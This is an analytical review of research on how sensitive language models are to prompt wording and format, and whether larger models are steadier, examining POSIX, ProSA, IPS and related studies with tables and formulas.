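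Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two leading models of early 2025 on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, spreads for the two leading models still reached 8 to 10 points. Seleznyov and colleagues interpret the overall difference as a sign that scaling improves robustness.

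The difference is large, but size is only one possible cause. The four models come from four developers, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1. The prompts may also have differed. Seleznyov and colleagues' example prompt for the two leading models includes an instruction to output only the answer, "WITHOUT ANY OTHER TEXT". If the smaller models did not receive this instruction, some of their extra spread may come from correct answers in the wrong form. Within a single model family, the evidence here for a shrinking gap comes from models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and applies only when answers are chosen by probability ranking.

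## Do answer probabilities become steadier as models grow?

Larger models did not have consistently steadier answer probabilities in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments with POSIX, an index of how much those probabilities move when the prompt changes. On multiple-choice questions, the index nearly doubled with size in one model family. In the other, it fell with size when the researchers changed the wording and hardly moved when they changed the format. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the largest model in each family had the steadiest accuracy when they scored answers by probability ranking, but that method only records which option comes first.

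### The models and datasets

Chatterjee and colleagues compared OLMo, an open model series from the Allen Institute for AI, at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion. They tested the base and chat versions of Llama-2 at both sizes, but not the 70B model.

Each question had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. The index was calculated separately for each kind of change, and once more for a mixture of all three. None of these prompts contained solved examples. The original MMLU template was `Q:{}\n(A){} (B){} (C){} (D){}\nA:`. The other templates vary its capitals, spaces, colons and line breaks, or use the full words "Question" and "Answer".

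The models generated five tokens for each MMLU question and 30 for each of 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca. Chatterjee and colleagues changed only the template on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, because a typing error in a logical expression can change the problem and there is often no way to paraphrase a numerical problem.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

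These are the MMLU results for the base models. A lower value means steadier probabilities.

| Change to the prompt | OLMo 1B | OLMo 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.089 | 0.197 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| Templates | 0.896 | 1.672 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.102 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| Mixture | 0.602 | 1.134 | 0.821 | 0.677 |

The larger OLMo model was at least 85% more sensitive to every kind of change than the smaller one. In Llama-2, sensitivity to paraphrases fell by 42% from 7B to 13B, while sensitivity to templates rose by 4%. In the chat versions of Llama-2, sensitivity to paraphrases also fell, from 0.135 to 0.095, and sensitivity to templates rose from 0.809 to 0.858.

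This split is easy to miss because the POSIX paper's abstract says only that more parameters do not necessarily reduce sensitivity, and the plots that compare sizes on MMLU use the mixture. For Llama-2, sensitivity on the mixture fell by 18%, but the separate figures in an appendix show that all of the improvement came from spelling and wording.

### Results on open-ended requests and reasoning tasks

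The split did not appear on Alpaca, where Llama-2-13B scored slightly lower than the 7B model on every type of variation: 0.141 against 0.146 for spelling errors, 0.177 against 0.202 for templates, 0.225 against 0.252 for paraphrases and 0.249 against 0.271 for the mixture. The 13B chat model also scored lower than the 7B chat model on every type.

On Alpaca, the index for paraphrases rose by about half, from 0.185 in the smaller OLMo model to 0.281 in the larger one. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the two models as comparable on that dataset, which is fair for templates but not for paraphrases. Sensitivity to paraphrases rose with size in OLMo and fell in Llama-2 on both datasets where they measured it.

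The results for templates are less consistent:

| Models compared | MMLU | Alpaca | Big-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 0.896 to 1.672 | 0.355 to 0.369 | 1.021 to 1.029 |
| Llama-2 base, 7B to 13B | 1.12 to 1.16 | 0.202 to 0.177 | 0.729 to 0.851 |
| Llama-2 chat, 7B to 13B | 0.809 to 0.858 | 0.164 to 0.134 | 0.989 to 0.972 |

Six of the nine comparisons show an increase and three a decrease, and several of the changes are tiny, so there is no sign of a general fall in format sensitivity. The claim that size helps with wording but not with format fits Llama-2 on MMLU, though applying it more widely would be hard to justify.

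Comparing the MMLU column with the Alpaca column is also risky because the index divides by response length. If a new template mainly affects the first few tokens, Alpaca's longer responses dilute the effect. For Llama-2-7B, multiplying the index by response length gives 5.6 on MMLU and about 6.1 on Alpaca, so the total change in log-probability may be similar. Comparing model sizes on one dataset mostly avoids this problem.

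### How reliable are the differences?

Chatterjee and colleagues report a ± figure with every value, such as 0.160 ± 0.160 for Llama-2-7B with paraphrases, but do not define it. It is almost certainly the standard deviation of the index across questions. If it were the standard error of the average over roughly 14,000 questions, the standard deviation across questions would be about 19, which is hardly credible when the average is 0.160.

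The ± figures therefore show how much questions differ from one another. A standard deviation as large as the average usually means that paraphrasing barely affects most questions and strongly affects a few. The template index changes by 0.04 from Llama-2-7B to 13B, about a tenth of the 7B model's standard deviation of 0.377. For OLMo, it increases by 0.776, almost four times the 1B model's standard deviation of 0.205, so the reversal is large even compared with the variation between questions.

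Wide variation between questions does not make the averages unreliable, because there are so many questions. If the two models have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $N$ questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{N}}$$

The standard error for the Llama-2 template results on MMLU is about 0.005, so even the rise of 0.04 is probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. OLMo's rise of 0.008 on Big-Bench Hard could easily be chance, since the standard error with 2,700 questions is about 0.010.

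The formula leaves out the more serious uncertainties. All the MMLU questions share the same 20 templates, and a different 20 might have favoured the other model. This could happen if larger models respond to different parts of a prompt than smaller ones do, because the choice of edits could then determine which size looks steadier. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* provides some evidence of such a difference. Liu and Chu replaced single words in a template with synonyms and measured how far the model's internal representation of the prompt moved. Changes in the second half of the template had the larger effect in the smaller Qwen1.5 models, but changes in the first half did in the 4B version. Llama 3.2 showed a weaker form of this shift between 1B and 3B, but the older GPT-2 and Pythia series did not.

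The format and wording changes in the POSIX experiments also differ in position. The templates change the label immediately before the answer, for example from "A:" to "ANSWER:", while the paraphrases change only the question. Some of the apparent sensitivity to format could therefore be sensitivity to changes close to the answer.

With only two sizes per family, it is also hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. On MMLU paraphrases, Mistral-7B scored 0.108 and Llama-3-8B 0.110, compared with 0.160 for Llama-2-7B. They had most of Llama-2-13B's advantage over Llama-2-7B, with little or no increase in size. Better training could plausibly produce the same improvement as more parameters. Qin and colleagues, who compared more sizes within each series and used a different measure, did find that sensitivity to templates falls with size.

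### Why might format sensitivity persist?

The template values on MMLU are surprisingly high. An index of 1.12 per token over five tokens means that changing the template typically makes a response about 270 times more or less probable ($e^{5 \times 1.12} \approx 270$). The corresponding factor for paraphrases is only 2.2. If a model is uncertain between B and C, the probability of B could easily double or halve, but a factor of 270 is larger than ordinary uncertainty between four letters would suggest.

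A more likely explanation is that the template affects the form of the answer. A base model might write "B" after one template, "(B)" after another and the full text of option B after a third. These answers all mean the same thing, but each could be very improbable under a template that favors a different form.

Most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. Some of the POSIX templates put a space after the colon and others do not, so changing the template could shift probability from one token for "B" to the other. This would raise the index even though the model's choice had not changed.

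This explanation is a guess, but it fits two other results. Adding one solved example, which shows the model what form the answer should take, lowered Llama-2-7B's template index by more than half. In Seleznyov and colleagues' tests, larger models became steadier in which option they preferred but not in writing it exactly as expected. Greater size may likewise have steadied Llama-2's choice between options but not how it writes that choice. Hua and colleagues similarly object that log-likelihood scoring often overlooks correct answers that are worded differently.

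### Why might a 1B model look steadier than a 7B one?

Chatterjee and colleagues take their results as evidence that accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties. The index doesn't use correct answers, so a model that answered "B" to every prompt with the same probability would score zero, the best possible score, and get about a quarter of MMLU right. OLMo-1B may look steady partly because its answers barely depend on the prompt, though this is an interpretation that Chatterjee and colleagues did not test.

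Accuracy figures from Gu and colleagues complicate this explanation. They gave base models five solved examples and asked them to answer MMLU questions by letter. They also scored the models on the text of each option, without showing any letters.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% |
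| Llama-2 13B | 55.8% | 47.6% |

Guessing would give 25%, so both OLMo models were close to guessing when they answered by letter. (This assumes that Chatterjee and colleagues used the original OLMo-7B, the release they cite. A version from April 2024 reached 54.4%.) The 7B model therefore can't be reacting more because it works out the answers while the 1B model guesses. Scores by option text show that the 7B model had learned more, but little of that knowledge showed when it answered by letter.

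The OLMo reversal on MMLU is therefore weak evidence about whether useful answers become less steady with size, because the letters both models chose were almost unrelated to the questions. The larger model may have learned more about how documents with different layouts continue, and so changed its guesses more when the layout changed. It may also have been more confident in its guesses, which raises the index whenever a guess changes.

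Among the other models, steadiness under paraphrasing roughly tracks accuracy. Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B all scored above 55% by letter in Gu and colleagues' tests, and their paraphrase indices were between 0.093 and 0.110. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B were less accurate and less steady, with indices of 0.160 and 0.189. OLMo-1B is the exception, with the lowest accuracy of the six but an index of 0.102. This pattern would be expected if very weak models hardly react to a question, somewhat better ones react erratically, and strong ones treat questions with the same meaning alike. But six models from three developers are too few to establish it, particularly as accuracy was measured using prompts with solved examples and the indices using prompts without them.

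*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* offers a little independent support for the idea that very small models react less to templates. It reports how much of the variation in a model's raw output scores came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of the 11 models, and the two exceptions were the smallest versions of GPT-2. However, two of those nine models also had about half a billion parameters or fewer, so small size alone doesn't explain the exceptions.

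OLMo's two sizes also differ in more than parameter count. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMo* that they trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 2.46 trillion, or about 2,000 and 350 tokens per parameter. The 1B model uses the same table of numbers to read and predict tokens, while the 7B model uses separate tables, and their learning rates differed. Any of these differences could have contributed to the near doubling of the index, though none obviously explains it.

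## Does ProSA show that larger models are more robust?

ProSA gives only limited support to the idea that larger models are more robust, although later papers often cite it for that. Zhuo and colleagues report "larger models exhibiting enhanced robustness" in their abstract, but the results in their section on model size are more mixed. The largest Llama 3 model was the most robust they tested, but two of the smallest models ranked just behind it, and robustness barely changed with size among the Qwen1.5 models.

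### Eight models and twelve prompts

All eight models are open chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen1.5 at 7, 14 and 72 billion, InternLM2 at 7 and 20 billion, and Mistral-7B. InternLM2 comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhuo and colleagues work.

Each model answered questions from four datasets. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and ARC-Challenge has four-option questions about elementary science. MATH has high school competition problems, and HumanEval has short programming problems. Only the MATH prompts contained solved examples, four in each.

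The twelve prompts change format and wording together, so ProSA cannot show which matters more. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* reprints the multiple-choice versions. One contains just the question, the options on separate lines and the word "Answer:". Another opens with "You are a very helpful AI assistant" and puts all the options on one line. In these versions, the emotional appeals seem to be just polite wording, such as "Please answer the following question".

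Only three of the twelve prompts tell the model to reply with a letter, which could affect the results. In one of ProSA's examples, the right answer is option D, "displaying data". The prompt doesn't ask for a letter, and InternLM2-7B begins its reply with "A physical model would be least helpful for the purpose of displaying data". This is correct, but a marking rule that looked for the first option letter would take "A" as the answer. On MATH, ProSA used Llama3-70B to help with marking and avoid such errors. If its rule for multiple-choice questions was cruder, part of the sensitivity it measured on those questions reflects how consistently a model names a letter, which need not depend on the model's size.

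### Results by model size

Zhuo and colleagues calculated each model's PSS, the chance that two random prompts lead to one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and averaged it over the four datasets. Llama3-70B had the lowest average, followed by InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B. Zhuo and colleagues call the low averages of these two small models counter-intuitive. The three Qwen1.5 models had similar averages despite a tenfold difference in parameters.

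The Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 comparisons cover almost the same size range, 8 to 70 billion parameters for Llama 3 and 7 to 72 billion for Qwen1.5. If size alone made models more robust, both families should have improved. InternLM2 may even have become less robust with size, since its 7B model is among the three leaders but its 20B model is not.

Three model families would be weak evidence even if they agreed. If size made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, all three would favour the larger model one time in eight. Qin and colleagues, who do find a size effect, used 50 models.

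The sentence in the abstract better fits another of Zhuo and colleagues' experiments. When they added solved examples to the prompts, the larger Qwen1.5 models became more robust by a wider margin than the smaller ones.

Averaging over four datasets also hides large differences between tasks. Qwen1.5-14B was robust on CommonsenseQA but the most sensitive of the eight models on MATH. A different choice of datasets could therefore have changed the ranking and perhaps the apparent effect of size.

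### Open-ended requests

Zhuo and colleagues also tested five of the models on requests with no single right answer, using 805 from LC AlpacaEval 2.0 and 500 harder ones from Arena Hard Auto. GPT-4o and an earlier version of GPT-4 each rewrote every request, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. For each rewriting model and benchmark, annotators compared 100 rewrites with their originals and judged that 88% to 92% had the same meaning, so about one rewrite in ten may have changed the request a little.

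A version of GPT-4 graded each response from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference model's response. PSS is the average difference in grade between responses to two versions of the same request.

| Model | PSS, LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | PSS, Arena Hard Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.013 | 0.266 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.016 | 0.258 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.022 | 0.249 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.036 | 0.250 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.022 | 0.249 |

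The larger models show no sign of being more robust. On Arena Hard, PSS was 0.008 lower for the larger Llama 3 model and 0.001 higher for the larger Qwen1.5 model, and both differences are too small to mean much. On AlpacaEval, the larger model was slightly less robust in both families.

For comparison, Zhuo and colleagues calculated the average difference in grade between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on the same requests, which was 0.167 on AlpacaEval and 0.275 on Arena Hard. Rewording a hard request therefore changed the grade almost as much as switching to a model with about nine times as many parameters. They conclude that these models are robust to rewording on simple requests but sensitive to it on difficult ones.

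The Arena Hard result may partly reflect the judge, GPT-4. It chooses among five verdicts, which Zhuo and colleagues convert to grades 0.25 apart. For all five models, grades differ by about one step on average between versions of a prompt. Five models from three developers would not obviously be this similar in their sensitivity, but they would be if much of the variation came from GPT-4 switching between neighbouring verdicts. Having each model answer an unchanged prompt several times would show how much the grades vary without rewording. If they varied by nearly 0.25, the benchmark would be too noisy to reveal a size effect.

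### Closed models on HumanEval

Zhuo and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only on the programming problems. Both models were among the strongest of 2024, but their developers have not published their sizes, so this comparison tests whether more capable models, rather than larger ones, are more robust.

PSS is hard to compare between models with different accuracy. For average accuracy $A$ over $n$ prompts, the highest possible value is

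$$\text{PSS}_{\max} = \frac{2n}{n-1}\,A(1-A)$$

A model would reach this limit if it had the same success rate on every problem. With 12 prompts, the limit is 0.54 for Llama3-8B and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The last column of the table below gives each model's PSS divided by its limit. This ratio shows how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the prompt, rather than from some problems being harder than others.

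| Model | Average accuracy | PSS | Highest possible PSS | PSS as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 18% |
| Llama3-70B | 70.8% | 0.07 | 0.45 | 16% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 0.39 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 43% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two most accurate models, were about twice as sensitive as Llama3-70B. The gap is even wider relative to the maximum sensitivity possible at each model's accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues report that PSS falls roughly linearly as accuracy rises among their open models on HumanEval, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly don't fit this pattern.

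Llama 3's sensitivity score falls by 0.03 from 8B to 70B, but the rise in accuracy alone would produce about half of that fall. The rest could be chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the standard error of the difference could be as high as 0.02. By the same estimate, the gap of 0.08 between GPT-4o and Llama3-70B is unlikely to be chance.

### Why GPT-4o looked less steady

Zhuo and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Llama3-70B problem by problem to find out where the gap came from. Each model solved the problems it was good at under all twelve prompts. On problems that were difficult for them, Llama3-70B tended to fail whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some prompts and failed under others.

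If GPT-4o solves a hard problem under four of the twelve prompts, its PSS for that problem is 0.48. If Llama3-70B fails under all twelve, its PSS is 0, the best possible score. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities", but most programmers would presumably prefer the model that sometimes solves the problem.

As a model improves on a problem, its PSS rises from zero, peaks when half the prompts succeed, and falls back to zero, which complicates any claim about size and PSS. A larger model will look steadier on a dataset where it turns occasional successes into reliable ones, but less steady where it begins to solve problems that the smaller model never solved. Both can happen in the same dataset, so the average depends on how hard the questions are for the models being compared.

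MATH could easily be a case of this. All eight models did poorly on it, so a better model had plenty of room to gain partial successes. That may partly explain why Qwen1.5 did not improve with size on the four-dataset average, but checking this would require the results for each problem.

### Does confidence explain the differences?

Zhuo and colleagues trace prompt sensitivity to the model's confidence. They measured it on CommonsenseQA, where the model has to choose one option. For each question $q$ and each of the $n$ prompts, they took the probability of the model's most likely next token, and averaged over prompts:

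$$C_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_t P(t \mid x_{q,i})$$

where $x_{q,i}$ is question $q$ in prompt $i$ and $t$ is a possible token. They then grouped the questions by PSS. In all three models that they examined, confidence was highest on the questions with the lowest PSS and lower on the more sensitive ones.

One reason to expect this is that the same shift in log-odds can change an uncertain model's answer but leave a confident model's answer unchanged. Suppose a new prompt moves the log-odds between options A and B by 0.5 in favour of B. If the model previously gave A a probability of 0.55, that falls to 0.43 and the answer changes. If it gave A 0.95, the probability falls to 0.92 and the answer stays the same.

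But confidence may not be the whole cause. An easy question could produce both high confidence and a right answer under every prompt, without either causing the other. Some of the consistent, confident answers may also be wrong, since a question that the model always gets wrong has a PSS of zero.

Larger models would be more robust if they were more confident on the same questions and a change of prompt did not also move their log-odds further. ProSA provides no evidence on either condition. The three models were Mistral-7B, InternLM2-7B and InternLM2-20B, so only one family appears at two sizes. Zhuo and colleagues also warn that confidence cannot be meaningfully compared between models, because model and vocabulary sizes differ. Their result concerns which questions a given model answers steadily, and provides little evidence about which model is steadier.

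The assumption that changing the prompt affects larger models no more than smaller ones is also doubtful. In the POSIX experiments, changing the template shifted the log-probabilities of OLMo's responses almost twice as much at 7 billion parameters as at 1 billion. A larger model can be more confident and still change its answer as often as a smaller one if each change of prompt affects it more.

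*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* is about the size of that effect. It follows what happens inside 11 smaller models when one of ProSA's templates replaces another. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and $\Delta h$ is the difference between two prompts' representations, then the change in the log-probability of the next token $y$ is approximately limited by

$$\left|\Delta \log P(y)\right| \lesssim \left\lVert \nabla_h \log P(y) \right\rVert \cdot \left\lVert \Delta h \right\rVert$$

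The first factor on the right is how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the representation. The second is how far apart the two prompts are. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Within each model series, models with a higher limit tended to have a higher PSS.

An intervention on Qwen1.5-4B supports the link. When the researchers replaced one prompt's internal representation with the other's halfway through the model, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.06. Replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced the difference to 0.73. Some reduction was inevitable because the later layers then start from a shared representation, so the experiment is better evidence of where the difference is carried than of why it arises. The formula is also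 reliable only when the two representations are close, and a distance of 70 may be too large.

This account and ProSA's can both be true, because this one concerns how far a prompt moves the probabilities and ProSA's concerns how far they must move before the answer changes. Neither implies that adding parameters will make a model more robust. The limit can rise or fall with size, depending on what the larger model has learned.

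### How later papers cite ProSA

Several later papers treat the size effect as an established finding. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites ProSA as finding larger models "comparatively more robust". Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, cites it for larger models being "generally more stable", but also ran new experiments on model size. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) adds that even high-capacity models are unstable in complex reasoning. It also incorrectly describes PSS as based on decoding confidence. PSS uses only the correctness or quality of answers.

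These citations match ProSA's abstract more closely than its results by model size. They all rely on the same eight models, so they add no evidence for a size effect. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) gives the more accurate reading, that larger models are "not uniformly more robust".

The difference matters when researchers use the claim to predict how new models will behave. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests how language models make economic decisions, cites ProSA as a reason to expect relatively little prompt sensitivity in the large frontier models it tests. But the only frontier models in ProSA were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on HumanEval they were more sensitive than either Llama 3 model.

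The expectation held in their own test. They gave six newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a task about patience with money, in 36 versions that used different people's names. The model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the name had no significant effect. Changing a name is a mild test, though, because the layout and the rest of the wording stay the same. The test also included no small models from the same families, so it cannot show whether size made the answers steady.

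## Which other studies find that larger models are steadier?

The best evidence that larger models are steadier comes from Qin and colleagues, who compared up to seven sizes within one model series, while ProSA compared at most three. Qin and colleagues measured the influence of word combinations rather than changes in answers, so it is hard to tell from their results what a user would notice. Three other studies looked at scores or answers directly and mostly agree, but their evidence about size is weaker.

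### Splitting a score into interactions

Qin and colleagues begin with one number for each question. If the model gives the correct option letter a probability of $p$, the score is the log-odds

$$v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They then replace some words of the question and options with a placeholder token and recalculate the score. They repeat this for every combination of hidden and visible words. The template's own words, such as "Answer:", always stay visible.

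Qin and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. To add some invented numbers, suppose the score for "beginner" is 0.2 with both words hidden, 0.3 with only "green" visible, 0.5 with only "hand" visible and 2.6 with both visible. Alone, "green" adds 0.1 and "hand" adds 0.3, which would bring the score to 0.6. The other 2.0 comes from the combination, and this is the interaction between the two words. For any set of words $S$, the interaction is

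$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

where $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible. With two words this gives 2.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.0. All the interactions together, plus the score with everything hidden, add up exactly to the original score.

This exact match would hold for any function of the words, so it is not evidence that the model uses these combinations internally. Qin and colleagues say they found the "internal root cause" of prompt sensitivity. That seems too strong, because they calculate the interactions entirely from the model's outputs. Their more informative result is that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the scores.

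The full method also includes interactions in which any one word of a set is enough, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a complaint. A 13-word question needs 8,192 masked versions and has 16,384 interactions under each template. Each extra word doubles both numbers, so the method suits short questions. For longer inputs, Qin and colleagues merged words into phrases and never masked minor words.

### Comparing the interactions across templates

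The five templates differ in whether they use "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". In one example, the model is asked which animal does not lay eggs, and its answer changes from dogs to chickens when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS". The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changes, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.52 to −0.06.

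Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity, or IPS, averages such changes. Qin and colleagues first rescale the interactions under each template so that the largest has a size of 1. They keep the set $\Omega$ of interactions that are larger than 0.1 under at least one of two templates, $T$ and $T'$, and calculate

$$\text{IPS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{T,T'}\left[\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{S\in\Omega}\frac{\left|\tilde I_S(T)-\tilde I_S(T')\right|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\tilde I_S(T)|+|\tilde I_S(T')|\right)}\right]$$

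where $\tilde I_S$ is the rescaled interaction and the averages run over questions and pairs of templates. The change from 0.62 to 0.61 contributes about 0.03. An interaction that doubles contributes 0.67. Any change of sign contributes 2, the maximum, so the four-word interaction above counts as completely unstable, and so would one that went from 0.12 to −0.01.

IPS and POSIX can disagree because of the rescaling. If a new template doubled every interaction, the model's confidence could change a lot and POSIX would rise, but IPS would be zero.

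IPS also picks up many changes that don't affect the answer. In individual cases where both templates led to the same answer, 60% to 80% of the important interactions still changed sign, more than doubled, or shrank by more than half. Across the 50 models, IPS is negatively correlated with output consistency, as expected if it measures something relevant. But these models differ in family and ability, so the correlation does not show how many more answers would stay the same if a larger version of one model had an IPS 0.2 lower.

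### How much IPS falls with size

Half of the 50 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Qin and colleagues used six series to study size. These are the results on ARC, a set of science questions:

| Series | Parameters, in billions | IPS, in the same order | Fall from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 7, 13, 70 | 1.716, 1.628, 1.507 | 12% |
| Llama-2 chat | 7, 13, 70 | 1.691, 1.541, 1.433 | 15% |
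| Qwen2 instruct | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 1.669, 1.477, 1.368, 1.304 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 1.684, 1.676, 1.606, 1.565, 1.454, 1.430, 1.268 | 25% |
| Qwen3 instruct | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1.668, 1.639, 1.484, 1.499, 1.425, 1.406 | 16% |
| OLMo-2 instruct | 1, 7, 13, 32 | 1.739, 1.629, 1.631, 1.623 | 7% |

IPS falls in 19 of the 21 steps up in model size, so the trend holds within families. Qin and colleagues report the same conclusion on MMLU and with other cut-offs for counting an interaction as important.

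The effect of model size varies a lot between model families. From 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters, IPS falls by 5% in Qwen2, 12% to 15% in Llama-2 and 19% in Qwen2.5. OLMo-2 barely improves beyond 7B. In Qwen3, IPS rises slightly from 4B to 8B, but those two models also had different placeholder tokens, so the rise may not be due to size.

In the older OLMo series, which was not part of the size comparison, the larger model is less steady, with an IPS of 1.699 for the 7B model and 1.632 for the 1B model. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same result for these two models using POSIX, so it is less likely to be an artifact of either measure.

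Larger models are steadier by this measure, but none is close to steady. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest IPS, at 1.268, which is the value the formula would give if every important interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5 between templates. For Mistral-7B, which has the highest IPS at 1.752, the factor would be about 15.

A lower IPS also doesn't always mean steadier scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study in which scores varied slightly more across prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat than for the 7B version, even though the 70B model's IPS is 15% lower.

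Qin and colleagues' main results concern format, but they also tested paraphrased and reordered instructions from Dolly, a collection of open-ended requests, and report that larger models were again less sensitive. The evidence on wording is more limited because their work on these requests relied mainly on Llama-2. The comparison is also less direct because a paraphrase changes some of the words whose interactions they were tracking.

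### Which interactions become steadier

Qin and colleagues grouped the interactions by whether they involve up to a third of the input words, between one and two thirds, or more than two thirds. In a 13-word question, these groups cover 1 to 4 words, 5 to 8 and 9 to 13. Interactions among few words were the least sensitive to the template in every model, and those among many words were the most sensitive.

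Increasing model size mainly reduced the sensitivity of interactions among few words. It had a smaller effect on interactions among a moderate number of words and made little difference to those among many. Qin and colleagues found this surprising because interactions among few words were already the steadiest. They suggest that models learn stable versions of simple patterns more easily than of complex ones.

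Some of this pattern could come from the arithmetic. An interaction among $k$ words adds and subtracts $2^k$ different scores. If a new template shifted each score by an independent random amount of typical size $\varepsilon$, the interaction would typically shift by

$$\sqrt{2^k}\;\varepsilon$$

which is $2\varepsilon$ for two words and $32\varepsilon$ for ten. A larger model with smaller shifts overall could then have visibly steadier interactions among few words, while those among many words stayed close to the maximum of 2. Real shifts are not independent, so this is only a reason for caution. It does mean that the result can't yet support a claim that size leaves complex reasoning as fragile as before.

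### Moving the solved examples

Moving solved examples within a prompt changes the order of the text but not its format or wording. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested this with ten open models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They put the same five examples at the start or end of the system prompt, which holds general instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message. The default was the start of the user's message, just before the question.

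On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the default position to the start of the system prompt changed fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's answers but more than 20% of the 3B model's. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, although Meta released them in different versions of it.

Cobbina and Zhou describe a "weak scaling law" on MMLU, where the changes in answers and accuracy gradually shrink as models grow. The trend is based on all ten models together, so differences between developers could contribute to it.

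Arithmetic and summarization don't fit the trend. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moving the examples changed more than 90% of answers for nearly every model. Moving them from the start of the system prompt to the end of the user's message lowered the share of answers that improved from 42% to 11% for the 3B Llama model, but raised it from 21.5% to 88% for the 70B Llama model.

Putting the examples after the text changed nearly 100% of summaries, even for the largest models. The figure is this high partly because Cobbina and Zhou counted a summary as changed if its similarity to a reference summary moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a modest rewording could cause.

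Putting the examples last may also test more than robustness, because the prompt then ends with a solved example instead of the question. The model may fail to identify which question to answer, which is a somewhat different problem from sensitivity to an extra colon. On MMLU, average accuracy was about 69% in each of the three earlier positions but only 45% in the last one.

### Different phrasings in GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM

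An earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), covered 32 models released from 2020 to 2023. It found that models became more stable across phrasings as developers made them larger and tuned them to follow instructions. "Less reliable" in the title refers to other problems, namely that the newer models still failed on some easy questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer where older ones had given no usable answer.

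The study used 15 natural phrasings for each of five benchmarks: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. Format and wording changed together, as they do between "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =".

Zhou and colleagues define stability as the chance that an answer stays correct, or stays not correct, under another randomly chosen phrasing:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{correct}' \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{not correct}' \mid \text{not correct})\Big]$$

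The prime marks the result under the second phrasing. They rescale $s$, which runs from 0.5 to 1, to a scale from 0 to 100. With a little algebra, the rescaled value turns out to be

$$100\left(1 - \frac{\text{PSS}}{\text{PSS}_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\text{PSS}_{\max}$ is again the highest PSS possible at the model's accuracy. Unlike PSS alone, this measure does not favour models with very high or very low accuracy.

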